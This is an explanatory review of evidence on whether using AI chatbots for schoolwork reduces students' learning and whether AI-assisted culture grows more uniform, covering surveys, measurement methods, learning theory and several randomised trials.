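# AI use, student learning and cultural staleness: what the evidence shows

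## The two worries and how they are measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Its most common form is the conversational chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train to continue text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students have started using chatbots for homework, and many writers, designers and musicians have started using generative AI for drafts, pictures and songs. Critics often worry both that students who use AI learn less and that culture made with AI is becoming more alike and less new.

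Both worries are nearly impossible to test when stated loosely. The learning claim is that students who use AI for schoolwork can afterwards do less without it than if they had never used it. The culture claim is that the stories, pictures, songs and articles people make with AI are, taken as a whole, less varied or less new than what the same people would have made without it.

Both claims are hard to test, mainly because they involve a comparison with something that did not happen. Both could be true even if AI improves each piece of work. An essay written with a chatbot may deserve its high mark, but the mark is little evidence of what the student could write alone. A short story may be excellent and still closely resemble many others published that month. Either claim could also be true without the other. A class might learn a lot of history from an AI system and hand in thirty essays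 with the same outline, or students might get worse at writing while published novels stay as varied as ever.

### How many students use AI

More than half of American teenagers use AI for school, and the share is still rising. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* (Barnard, Fesler and Loeb) cites a 2025 survey by RAND, a US research institute, in which 54% of middle and high school students reported using AI for school. The survey was nationally representative, meaning that the pollsters chose or weighted their sample to match the country's population. The Pew Research Center (2026) separately found that 54% of the 1,458 teens it surveyed in September and October 2025 used chatbots for help with schoolwork, according to Angelo's *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (2026). Pew's 2024 figure was 26%, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork,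 survey finds* (2026), but that survey asked only about ChatGPT, so some of the increase comes from the wider question.

The best estimate of the share of American teenagers using AI for school in 2026 is 70%. It comes from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 that the polling organisation NORC carried out in April and May. Common Sense Media is a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of technology, and its AI institute takes some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates, but other surveys found similar figures. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports on an online survey of 3,000 secondary students in late 2025 by Britebound, a careers non-profit. It found that 67% used AI for school, 44% for both school and personal purposes and 23% for school only. In RAND's youth panel, which includes college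 students, the share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). K-12 Dive reports that the share rose from 30% to 46% among middle schoolers and from 49% to 63% among high schoolers.

Undergraduates use AI more. Chegg, an education-technology company, found in 2025 that 80% of students in rich countries used AI in their studies, and later polls found that 94% of British students did. Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026) quotes both figures from an Economist article.

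How students use AI matters more for the learning claim than how many use it. Outsourcing means having AI produce work the student was meant to do, rather than asking it to explain something or check an answer. Among the teens in the Common Sense Media survey who used AI for schoolwork, 63% got answers from it in at least one way: 25% used an answer as it came, 31% rewrote one to sound like themselves and 35% corrected or improved one. But 77% also used it for help without direct answers, such as brainstorming or feedback on their own draft. The two shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of users must do both, which makes it hard to sort teenagers into outsourcers and learners.

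All of these numbers depend on what students choose to admit. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed US undergraduates, who reported much more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. Either students understate their own misuse or they exaggerate their peers', and we cannot tell which from a survey alone.

### Measuring what a student has learned

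Assisted performance is how well someone does a task while AI is available. Unaided performance is how well the person does later without it, and researchers usually use this to measure learning. The two can move in opposite directions, so assisted performance alone can give the wrong idea of how much someone has learned. Barnard and colleagues describe an experiment in which high school students who practised mathematics with a general-purpose chatbot did better on the practice problems than students without AI, but worse on the closed-book exam that followed.

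*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of research relevant to schools, found that AI reliably improved students' work while they had access to it but had mixed effects when they were tested without it. Barnard and colleagues add that many studies measure performance only during AI use or shortly after. When interpreting any result about AI and learning, it therefore helps to know whether students could use AI during the test and how long after the lesson they took it.

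The learning claim can be true even if the skills students lose turn out not to matter. Adults will have AI at work, just as they have calculators, so anyone deciding what schools should teach can fairly ask whether unaided performance is worth testing.

It is also hard to compare students who use AI with those who don't, because their family backgrounds may differ. Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, reports from RAND's latest survey that richer parents use AI more and encourage their teens to use it more. If a school's AI users get better marks than its other students, the reason might therefore be tutors, quiet bedrooms and books at home. Family background can also make AI look harmful. In the Britebound survey, public school students whose parents lack a four-year degree were more likely than their peers to use AI only for getting answers. If those students later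 do badly, AI may have little to do with it.

A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning students at random either to use AI or to join a control group that does without it. Chance has no connection with income, ability or motivation, so the groups start out alike on average, and a later gap between them is probably due to the AI. Some gap will appear by luck even if the AI has no effect. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when luck alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that the AI had no effect.

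The measured benefit of an AI system also depends on what the control group does, so the same system might look good compared with no studying but unremarkable compared with a decent textbook. In their November 2026 update of the Stanford review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found several studies in which AI meant to support learning had no immediate benefit over ordinary reading materials or standard online practice.

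Researchers often can't run a trial because students have already started using AI on their own. They then look for a comparison that is nearly as good, and a common method is difference-in-differences. For example, the average mark might rise from 60 to 62 over a year at a school where students adopt AI, and from 58 to 63 at a similar school without AI. The adopters gain 2 marks and the others gain 5, so the estimated effect of AI is minus 3 marks, even though the adopters' marks went up. The estimate depends on the assumption that both schools would otherwise have improved at the same pace.

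Tests have different scales, so a gain of 3 marks means little to someone who has not seen the test. Researchers therefore express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. If scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, about two-thirds of students score within one standard deviation of the average, between 48 and 72. An effect of 0.25 SD on this test is a quarter of 12, or 3 marks.

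Percentiles make the size of this effect easier to understand. A student's percentile is the percentage of the group who score below them. Suppose a student in the middle of the control group, at the 50th percentile, has 60 marks. With the 3 extra marks she would score 63, which on a bell curve is higher than about 60% of the control group. She would move up to the 60th percentile, passing about ten people in a group of 100. An effect of minus 0.25 SD would move her down to the 40th. The same 3 extra marks would move a student from the 80th percentile to only about the 86th, because fewer students score near the top.

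An effect size in standard deviations (SD) depends on how widely scores vary among the students tested. In a selective class where everyone scores close to 60 and the SD is only 6, a 3-mark gain is 0.5 SD. Two studies can therefore report different effect sizes for the same improvement, which is a good reason not to rank AI products by effect size alone.

### Measuring variety

Ten thousand stories are too many to compare by eye, so researchers use software to measure whether they have become more alike. The software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores how close two lists are. This score, called semantic similarity, usually runs from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). Researchers average the score over every pair of texts, and a higher average means a less varied set.

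In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each write a short story, and a simple program gives each story three numbers for how much it is about the sea, crime and love. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and hardly any of them have such a clear meaning. Ana's story about a sea voyage gets 5, 0, 0. Ben's story about a burglar in love gets 0, 3, 4. Chloe's romance on a ferry gets 4, 0, 3.

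To compare two stories, we multiply the matching numbers in their lists, add up the results, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for every story here, so the divisor is always 25. For Ben and Chloe, the sum is 0×4 + 3×0 + 4×3 = 12, and 12/25 = 0.48.

Now all three write again with a chatbot. It polishes Ana's and Chloe's prose without changing their subjects. It suggests that Ben make his burglar a smuggler on the coast, and his story becomes 4, 3, 0. Readers rate all three stories higher than before.

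| | Written alone | Written with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of Ana's story (out of 10) | 6 | 7 |
| Rating of Ben's story | 4 | 7 |
| Rating of Chloe's story | 5 | 7 |
| **Average rating** | **5** | **7** |
| Similarity of Ana's and Ben's | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of Ana's and Chloe's | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of Ben's and Chloe's | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| **Average similarity** | **0.43** | **0.75** |

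Each writer has reason to be pleased, Ben most of all, but a reader who buys all three stories gets three tales of the sea. This is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of a whole set of works, even if each work is as good as before or better. Changing one story was enough to cause it, and rating each story separately could not have revealed it.

An average similarity of 0.75 can be interpreted only against a comparison set, such as stories that people wrote without AI, to the same brief and at similar length, scored by the same program. Another embedding program would give different numbers for the same stories, and stories written to the same brief resemble one another whoever writes them. Embeddings also capture what a text is about better than how it sounds, so two stories with the same plot but very different voices may score as nearly identical.

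### Alike now, or like the past

Cultural staleness is the claim that new culture increasingly repeats the old. People tend to confuse it with homogenisation, which is how much works from the same period resemble each other. Measuring staleness instead requires comparing works with those from earlier periods.

The toy stories can be homogenised without being stale, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the library's older books are all pure love stories, scored 0, 0, 5. Ana's chatbot-assisted story then has a similarity of 0 to them, Ben's 0 and Chloe's 0.6, an average of 0.2. The three new stories are much alike but quite unlike the older books, as happens when many writers take up a new genre. Or suppose the library already holds a sea voyage, a burglar's love affair and a ferry romance with exactly the same scores as the three stories written without AI. Those three new stories are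 still as varied as before, at 0.43, but each has a similarity of 1 to an old story, so the set is thoroughly stale without being homogenised.

Most studies of AI and culture measure only homogenisation, largely because it is easier to measure. An experimenter can gather a few hundred stories in an afternoon and compare them with each other. Testing for staleness requires a dated archive of earlier work and a way to tell whether new work was already drifting towards the old before AI arrived. It may have been, since people were already arguing about cultural stagnation before chatbots existed.

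## Why easier work might mean less learning

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that the study methods that feel easiest often produce the least lasting learning. Their work is the main reason to expect that students who hand their homework to AI will learn less. It also gives reasons to expect that some students will learn more with AI, because difficulty helps only learners who can overcome it.

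### What a student loses when AI does the homework

Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) tested how much it helps by giving 180 undergraduates four periods to learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group read the passage in all four periods. Another read it in the first and spent the other three writing down whatever they could remember, without feedback. Half the students took a final test five minutes later, and the rereaders recalled 83% of the passage's ideas while the self-testers recalled 71%. The other half took it after a week. The rereaders then recalled 40% and the self-testers 61%, although the rereaders had gone through the text about fourteen times and the self-testers three or four.

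A student who has a chatbot write her history essay and then reads it learns, at best, as much as she would from rereading a text. She could answer questions about it that afternoon but would probably forget much of it by the exam. If she hands it in unread, she misses even that short-term benefit.

How much learning a student loses by using AI depends on the assignment. *Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques* (Dunlosky, Rawson and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten study techniques and gave its top rating to practice testing and spreading study over time, and a low rating to rereading, highlighting and writing summaries. So a student who lets AI fill in a sheet of algebra problems probably loses more learning than one who lets it summarise a chapter.

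The finding most closely related to AI-written homework is the generation effect, which Bjork and Bjork (2011) define in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* as the long-term benefit of producing an answer over seeing someone else's. Dunlosky and colleagues describe an experiment in which undergraduates read sentences such as "The hungry man got into the car". Students who had to explain why the man did it could later say who had done what about 72% of the time. Students who were given an explanation managed about 37%, no better than students who got none. If this carries over to schoolwork, a clear explanation from a chatbot may teach less than the student's own clumsy one. However, remembering facts about strangers is very different from understanding photosynthesis, and a student who can't explain photosynthesis can't benefit from generating an explanation.

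Retrieval, generation and mixing different kinds of problem are all examples of what the Bjorks call desirable difficulties, conditions that slow a learner down in practice but improve later performance. In one study they cite, students who practised formulas for the volumes of solids in mixed order solved 63% of new problems a week later, against 20% for students who practised one formula at a time. The Bjorks explain such effects by distinguishing a memory's retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now, from its storage strength, which is how firmly it connects to other knowledge. The more easily something comes to mind, the less reviewing it adds to its storage strength. When AI writes the homework, the student doesn't have to search their memory at all, so on this theory the homework should add very little storage strength.

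Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, as students did with calculators long before AI. Hendrick (2026), in *The Death of the University Degree*, argues that chatbots are different. A student using a calculator still has to choose the method, but one who pastes a whole word problem into a chatbot hands over the whole task. Offloading should therefore harm learning most when AI does the step the lesson is meant to teach. A student who has AI fix the spelling in a physics report probably learns no less physics, and may have more attention left for it.

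Students may not notice when easier work teaches them less. Roediger and Karpicke asked their students how well they expected to remember the passage in a week, and the rereaders, who did worst, were the most confident. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) concluded from a review of such research that people often misunderstand how they learn. A student whose homework goes smoothly with AI can easily think she is learning, so her opinion that AI helps is weak evidence that it does.

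### How easier work could teach more

Homework without AI is often bad practice because a class of thirty usually gets the same worksheet, which is too easy for some students and too hard for others. Bjork and Bjork (2020) stress in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* that a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the background to deal with it, and they approve of practice schedules that adjust to each learner's past successes. One-to-one tutors adjust to the learner in this way all the time, and a chatbot can too, at any hour and for very little money, if the student asks for hints instead of the answer.

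There is older evidence that software can do part of a tutor's job. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, summarise research showing that programs that adapt to the student's level and give immediate corrections produce larger and more consistent gains than computers or internet access alone. Those programs generally set problems for the student to solve, so the evidence applies better to AI tutors than to ordinary chatbots, which will also solve the problems.

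Practice can reinforce mistakes, so immediate correction matters. A student who mishandles minus signs may repeat the error in twenty problems and find out a week later. A chatbot that checks each attempt catches the error at the first problem, and the student still does the recalling herself. Roediger and Karpicke found a large benefit from recall practice without giving feedback, and expected that feedback might increase it.

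Beginners may need even more help. A worked example is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution. A student who has never solved simultaneous equations can spend an hour on a pair of them and make no progress. She would do better to study two or three worked examples first, and a chatbot can write one for the exact problem she is stuck on. The benefit should shrink as she improves, because she could then work out the steps herself. It also depends on her eventually solving a problem without the chatbot.

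AI can also free time for better uses. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. These students worked as long as the others but spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and about three-quarters of that gain remained a week later. They also judged the size of the gain fairly accurately, which suggests that AI users don't always misjudge how much they learn.

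The conditions favoured AI, though. The researchers supervised the students, paid them partly by results, and made those who finished early wait until at least 50 minutes had passed, so students had little reason to rush. A teenager at home can finish early and do something else.

### An illustration: time multiplied by efficiency

Whether AI helps or harms can be put as a simple sum:

learning = practice time × learning per hour

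Suppose a student practises algebra for 10 hours a month and learns 1 unit an hour, or 10 units in all. With AI she learns 20% more per hour but practises 30% less, so she learns 7 × 1.2 = 8.4 units, 16% less than before. To learn 10 units in 7 hours, she would need to learn about 1.43 units an hour, a gain of about 43%.

To learn as much in less time, students need a percentage gain in learning per minute that is larger than the percentage cut in time. A 10% cut needs an 11% gain, and a 50% cut needs a 100% gain. A 30% cut is realistic. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) found that the time Chinese secondary students spent on a homework assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes after they started using AI. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, total time did not change, so students kept the full benefit of learning more per minute.

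The sum is too simple because it counts all hours equally. If the three lost hours were spent copying out neat versions, the student loses less than 16%. If AI did the thinking in the remaining seven hours, she also learns less per hour. At 0.8 units an hour, she would learn 5.6 units. She may also spend the saved time on French, and so learn less algebra but perhaps be better off overall.

### Why losses might grow

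Economists use the term dynamic complementarity for the idea that having skills now makes later learning easier. For example, Dunlosky and colleagues note that students who have forgotten their algebra can't build on it to learn calculus. By this reasoning, a student who has AI do this year's homework would also get less out of next year's lessons.

To extend the illustration, suppose a student starts with a skill of 100 and each year of study adds 20% to her current skill. With AI she learns 84% as much, so each year adds 16.8%.

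| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill without AI | 120.0 | 144.0 | 172.8 |
| Skill with AI | 116.8 | 136.4 | 159.3 |
| Gap | 3.2 | 7.6 | 13.5 |
| Gap if past skill made no difference | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 |

The gap widens each year even without complementarity, because the student keeps missing work, but complementarity makes it widen faster. Complementarity would also make gains grow faster, so a student who practised as long as before and learned 20% more per hour would be about 18 points ahead of the non-user after three years.

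If this is right, experiments that last a few hours or weeks understate the long-run effect, whether it is positive or negative. However, growing losses don't prove complementarity. Strömberg and colleagues found exam losses that built up over time, and they suggest complementarity and a weakening of students' capacity for sustained attention as reasons. But they also think students needed time to learn how to outsource work to AI effectively.

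### If everyone studies less

The loss described so far falls on the student who skips the work. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, argue that this loss could spread to everyone. They use a theoretical model to work out what would happen under certain assumptions, and do not test those assumptions on data.

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is what a whole community can use, such as how diseases work. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The argument requires the two to be complements, so that knowing the symptoms is useless to a doctor who doesn't understand disease. It also requires that people gain both kinds through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and also learns something that would help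 others. Her contribution to shared knowledge is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she makes the effort only to fix her own system.

AI agents then begin advising people on their individual cases. People have less reason to study, so they add less to the shared stock of knowledge. That stock shrinks unless people replenish it, because knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. A smaller stock makes studying one's own case less worthwhile, so people study even less.

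In the simplest version of the model, a person's chance of a good decision is the chance that her general understanding is right multiplied by the chance that she has read her own case correctly. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.6, so her chance of a good decision is 0.54. If AI raises her chance of reading her case correctly to 0.9, her chance of a good decision rises to 0.81. But if the chance that her general understanding is right later decays to 0.5, her chance of a good decision falls to 0.45, lower than before AI, even though the AI is just as accurate.

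How bad this gets depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Below 4, the community's general knowledge settles at a level above zero, but that level is lower the more accurate the AI is. Above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge moves towards having none, and once AI passes a certain accuracy, this happens to every community.

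In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, welfare is therefore highest when AI is only moderately accurate, so a regulator would do best to deliberately make AI advice less accurate. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the Stone Center, the MIT centre that published the paper, describes this policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call the remedy politically infeasible. A government would probably not tell hospitals to use worse diagnostic software, for example.

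They also point out that the paper does not estimate the elasticity, on which its prediction of collapse depends. An elasticity above 4 would be a very strong response, and institutions can limit it. According to the Stone Center, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it in professions with mandatory training. Compulsory lessons and closed-book exams should have a similar effect for schoolchildren, though they can most easily reduce their effort on homework.

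Several other assumptions could fail:

- **AI creates no general knowledge.** This is already false in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. When Acemoglu and colleagues add AI-generated knowledge to the model, the stock no longer falls to zero, but more accurate advice still shrinks it.
- **AI does not help people pool what they know.** If pooling improves only slowly as AI advances, the conclusion holds. Above a certain rate their proof no longer applies. A chatbot that can explain any textbook to anyone is arguably a very large improvement in pooling.
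- **Studying one's own case always adds to the shared stock in proportion.** If doubling one's effort added only about 1.4 times as much, collapse would require an elasticity above 8.
- **Advice is useless without understanding.** A patient can recover by taking the right pill without knowing any pharmacology. If AI advice already has the general knowledge built in, people could know much less and still decide well.
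- **People who study less do nothing useful with the effort they save.** Kallel and El Louadi suggest that they may turn to harder problems and add to the shared stock that way.
- **Each generation is alike and lives for one period.** Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, and argues that including them would change its main results about stability.

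The best evidence for the mechanism so far comes from programmers. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programming problems, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They caution that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats. That would still be a loss to shared knowledge, because other programmers with the same bug can't read those chats and could benefit from them only if an AI company trained its next model on them.

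## Experiments with ordinary chatbots in study and practice

There are theoretical reasons to expect both harm and benefit from AI, and randomised trials have found both. In the usual design, some people study or practise with an ordinary chatbot, which will normally do the whole task if asked, while others work without one. Everyone then takes a test alone. Chatbot users have done anywhere from much worse to somewhat better than the others.

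### Worse scores once the chatbot is gone

The clearest evidence of harm comes from school mathematics. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, report a trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, then the students practised problems and sat a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised, and both practice and exam marks counted towards their grades.

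The classes differed only in the help they had during practice, and the researchers chose at random which class got which:

- The control classes had their textbook and notes, and no laptop.
- The GPT Base classes had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. Its instructions contained the problem and told it to help the student solve it.
- The GPT Tutor classes had a chatbot running on the same model with much longer instructions. These included the correct solution and common mistakes, and told the model to give hints but never the full answer.

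Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group on the practice problems, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group. The control group averaged only 32 marks out of 100, so the loss was about 5 marks, or 0.19 SD. The GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group, so the hints prevented the harm but did not help students learn more than a textbook did.

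The students misjudged these effects. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

GPT Base often gave wrong answers, but it isn't clear that these harmed students' exam results. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered students' practice marks but had no clear effect on their marks for the matching exam problems. Students also lost about as many practice marks through its arithmetic errors, which a high schooler could have caught, as through its reasoning errors. This suggests that they copied without reading, as does the fact that their most common message was a request for the answer.

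If copying was the problem, a more accurate chatbot would not have solved it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three short online experiments with 1,222 American adults. They gave GPT-5 each problem's solution in advance, so it was almost never wrong. In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could use the chatbot. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The people who had lost the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

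That experiment exaggerated the harm. To leave out people who could not do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. Someone weak at fractions could pass this check by copying from GPT-5 but not by working alone. After all exclusions, the control group had lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of its 191, so the people left in the control group were probably better at fractions to begin with. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 new people, this time deciding whom to drop with a short test given before the AI group got the chatbot. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. That is 0.20 SD, almost the same as in the Turkish exam. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but that could be due to chance.

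A third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college admission test. People who had used GPT-5 on five questions got 76% of the next three right without it, compared with 89% for the control group.

The control group was warmed up after ten minutes of real practice, with the correct solution on screen after every mistake. The AI group would not have forgotten how to subtract fractions in that time, but it may have lost patience. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. Pay did not depend on right answers in these experiments, and there was no penalty for skipping. A student in an exam has more reason to keep trying, so the results on giving up may not carry over to school.

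Professional programmers also learned less when they had AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 of them to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a large difference of 0.74 SD, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them without AI.

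With 26 people in each group, the size of that loss is very uncertain. But the result is more credible because Tamkin and Shen both had some reason to hope for the opposite. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the control group did better at every level of experience.

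Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complains that people are treating the paper as proof that AI makes you slower and dumber. It proves neither, because the AI group took about as long as the control group, and the quiz covered one package that people had first encountered less than an hour before.

In all these trials, the test came within minutes of the practice. Barcaui (2025) instead tested 85 undergraduates after 45 days, which is much closer to the gap between homework and a final exam. Liu and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the harm from using ChatGPT in coursework can last.

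Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot use with note-taking among 344 pupils in English secondary schools who had to understand and remember texts. The note-takers did better, but the pupils with a chatbot may still have learned more than they would have by reading alone.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with and without AI, and warned that AI users build up a "cognitive debt". It adds less to this evidence than its title suggests. Liu and colleagues list it among the studies with small samples, and brain activity during a task does not measure what people remember or can do later. It also seems unsurprising that brains are less active when a chatbot does part of the writing.

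### Gains and null results

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Contractor and Reyes' trial, in which undergraduates wrote an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without ChatGPT. On a five-question test immediately afterwards, the control group got 56% right and the AI group about 63%. On a longer surprise test a week later, the control group got about 50% and the AI group 55%. The AI group's lead was smaller in percentage points on the second test, but it was 0.27 SD both times because scores on the second test varied less.

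The true effect could be much smaller or larger. The 95% confidence interval for the first test, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from about 0.02 to 0.51 SD. About a third of the students who were allowed to use AI did not use it, and Contractor and Reyes estimate the gain for those who did at 0.40 SD. Students who had been allowed AI while studying were also 13 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the test. This cheating explains some of the gain on the first test, but at most a third by the researchers' calculation.

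The essay finding is less secure than the test finding. The July 2026 version of Contractor and Reyes' paper reports that AI hardly improved the essays students wrote with it, but that a week later the same students wrote clearer and more relevant essays without it. In the March 2026 version, independent graders already rated the AI-assisted essays higher. The test result barely changed, from 0.25 SD in March to 0.27 SD in July.

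Contractor and Reyes cite two other trials with delayed tests, both of which found gains of 0.41 SD. Lira and colleagues (2025) tested people's cover-letter writing a day after they practised with AI, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) tested novice programmers a week after they used an early code generator. These results conflict with Barcaui's, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why.

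Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave students an AI tutor based on their course textbook, and Contractor and Reyes report that it raised exam scores by 0.34 SD. In their comparison of trials, unrestricted access to this tutor has a larger estimated benefit than restricted access, which suggests that making AI harder to reach does not always help students learn more.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 22 estimates from 13 randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. This is respectable, since the median effect of educational interventions in 747 trials is 0.10 SD. But the pool mixes ordinary chatbots with purpose-built tutors, and subjects from dentistry to English, so a teacher cannot infer much from the average about any one tool.

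Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found that access to a chatbot had no significant effect on learning on average. In June 2024 they taught beginners at a German university some Python through 24 short lessons with exercises. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. Everyone studied for 45 minutes and then took a test without AI, earning one euro for each question they solved. In the first trial, with 107 students, the AI group improved by 5.4 questions out of 20 and the control group by 4.8. In the second, with 69 students, the figures were 5.0 and 4.2.

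Chance could easily produce differences of this size. But after adjusting for students' backgrounds, the first trial's results are compatible with effects from a loss of about 0.2 SD to a gain of about 0.4 SD, a range that includes both the harm found in Turkey and the benefit that Contractor and Reyes found.

Some evidence suggests that weaker students gain least. Lehmann and colleagues found that AI helped students who already knew more about programming and harmed those who knew less. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, the gain was about 0.05 SD for students in the bottom quarter by college grades and between 0.19 and 0.29 SD for the rest. The trial was at a selective American college, so even the bottom quarter was fairly strong. Bastani and colleagues found little sign of such differences in their much larger sample.

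### Is outsourcing the reason?

The leading explanation for these mixed results is that people learn less when they outsource the work and more when they ask for explanations. Microsoft's research review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) gives a version of this explanation, in which AI harms students' skills when they use it to avoid the struggle that builds them. The explanation fits the theory of desirable difficulties and is probably at least partly right. But most of the evidence for it compares people who chose to use a chatbot in different ways, and people who copy answers differ in other ways from people who ask why an answer is right.

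Liu and colleagues' repeat of the fraction experiment shows the problem:

| Group in the repeated fraction experiment | Share of people with GPT-5 | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Used GPT-5 mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| Used it for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Reported not using it | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, with no access | – | 77% |

These results don't establish that copying lowered scores by 12 points or that hints did no harm. The people who ignored GPT-5 practised in almost the same way as the control group but scored 12 points higher, probably because they were already more able or keener. Those who copied from it may likewise have been unusually weak or bored. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on a test before the experiment, but it had only three easy problems, so it could miss a difference in ability or effort. They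 warn that this comparison does not necessarily show cause and effect.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how each programmer worked and sorted the AI users into six patterns. The 12 people in the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69% on the quiz, and the 12 in the low-scoring patterns averaged about 33%. Most people in the high-scoring patterns asked only conceptual questions, and the others asked the assistant to explain the code it wrote. Each pattern contains between two and seven people, and the best average, 86%, comes from two.

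The worst scores, 24%, came from four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to check and fix their code. They took longer than anyone else, but they had AI do the debugging, the skill on which the trial's two groups differed most.

The evidence from Contractor and Reyes' trial is also exploratory, because students chose how to use ChatGPT. A language model labelled the students' conversations by whether ChatGPT worked with the student or did the work. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 49% used it only for help, mostly to explain concepts, and 32% only had it do the work for them.

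| Effect compared with the control group, in SD | Students who had AI do the work | Students who had AI help them |
|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | +0.33 | +0.44 |
| Test, a week later | +0.19 | +0.29 |
| Essay quality, same day, with AI | +0.54 | +0.06 |
| Essay quality, a week later, without AI | +0.02 | +0.22 |

Students with some conversations of each kind count in both columns. The essay results fit the theory well, since the outsourcers' advantage disappeared when they no longer had the AI. The test results fit it less well, because a difference of 0.10 SD between groups this small means very little, and the students who outsourced did not score below the control group on either test. At most, this trial suggests that outsourcing may have wasted an opportunity, and it gives no evidence of harm.

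Students who outsourced their writing to ChatGPT may have lost little because the test measured their knowledge of the topic, not their writing. A student who had ChatGPT draft her paragraphs on carbon capture could still read about the subject. In the Turkish classes, by contrast, the exam tested the same procedure that GPT Base had carried out for the student.

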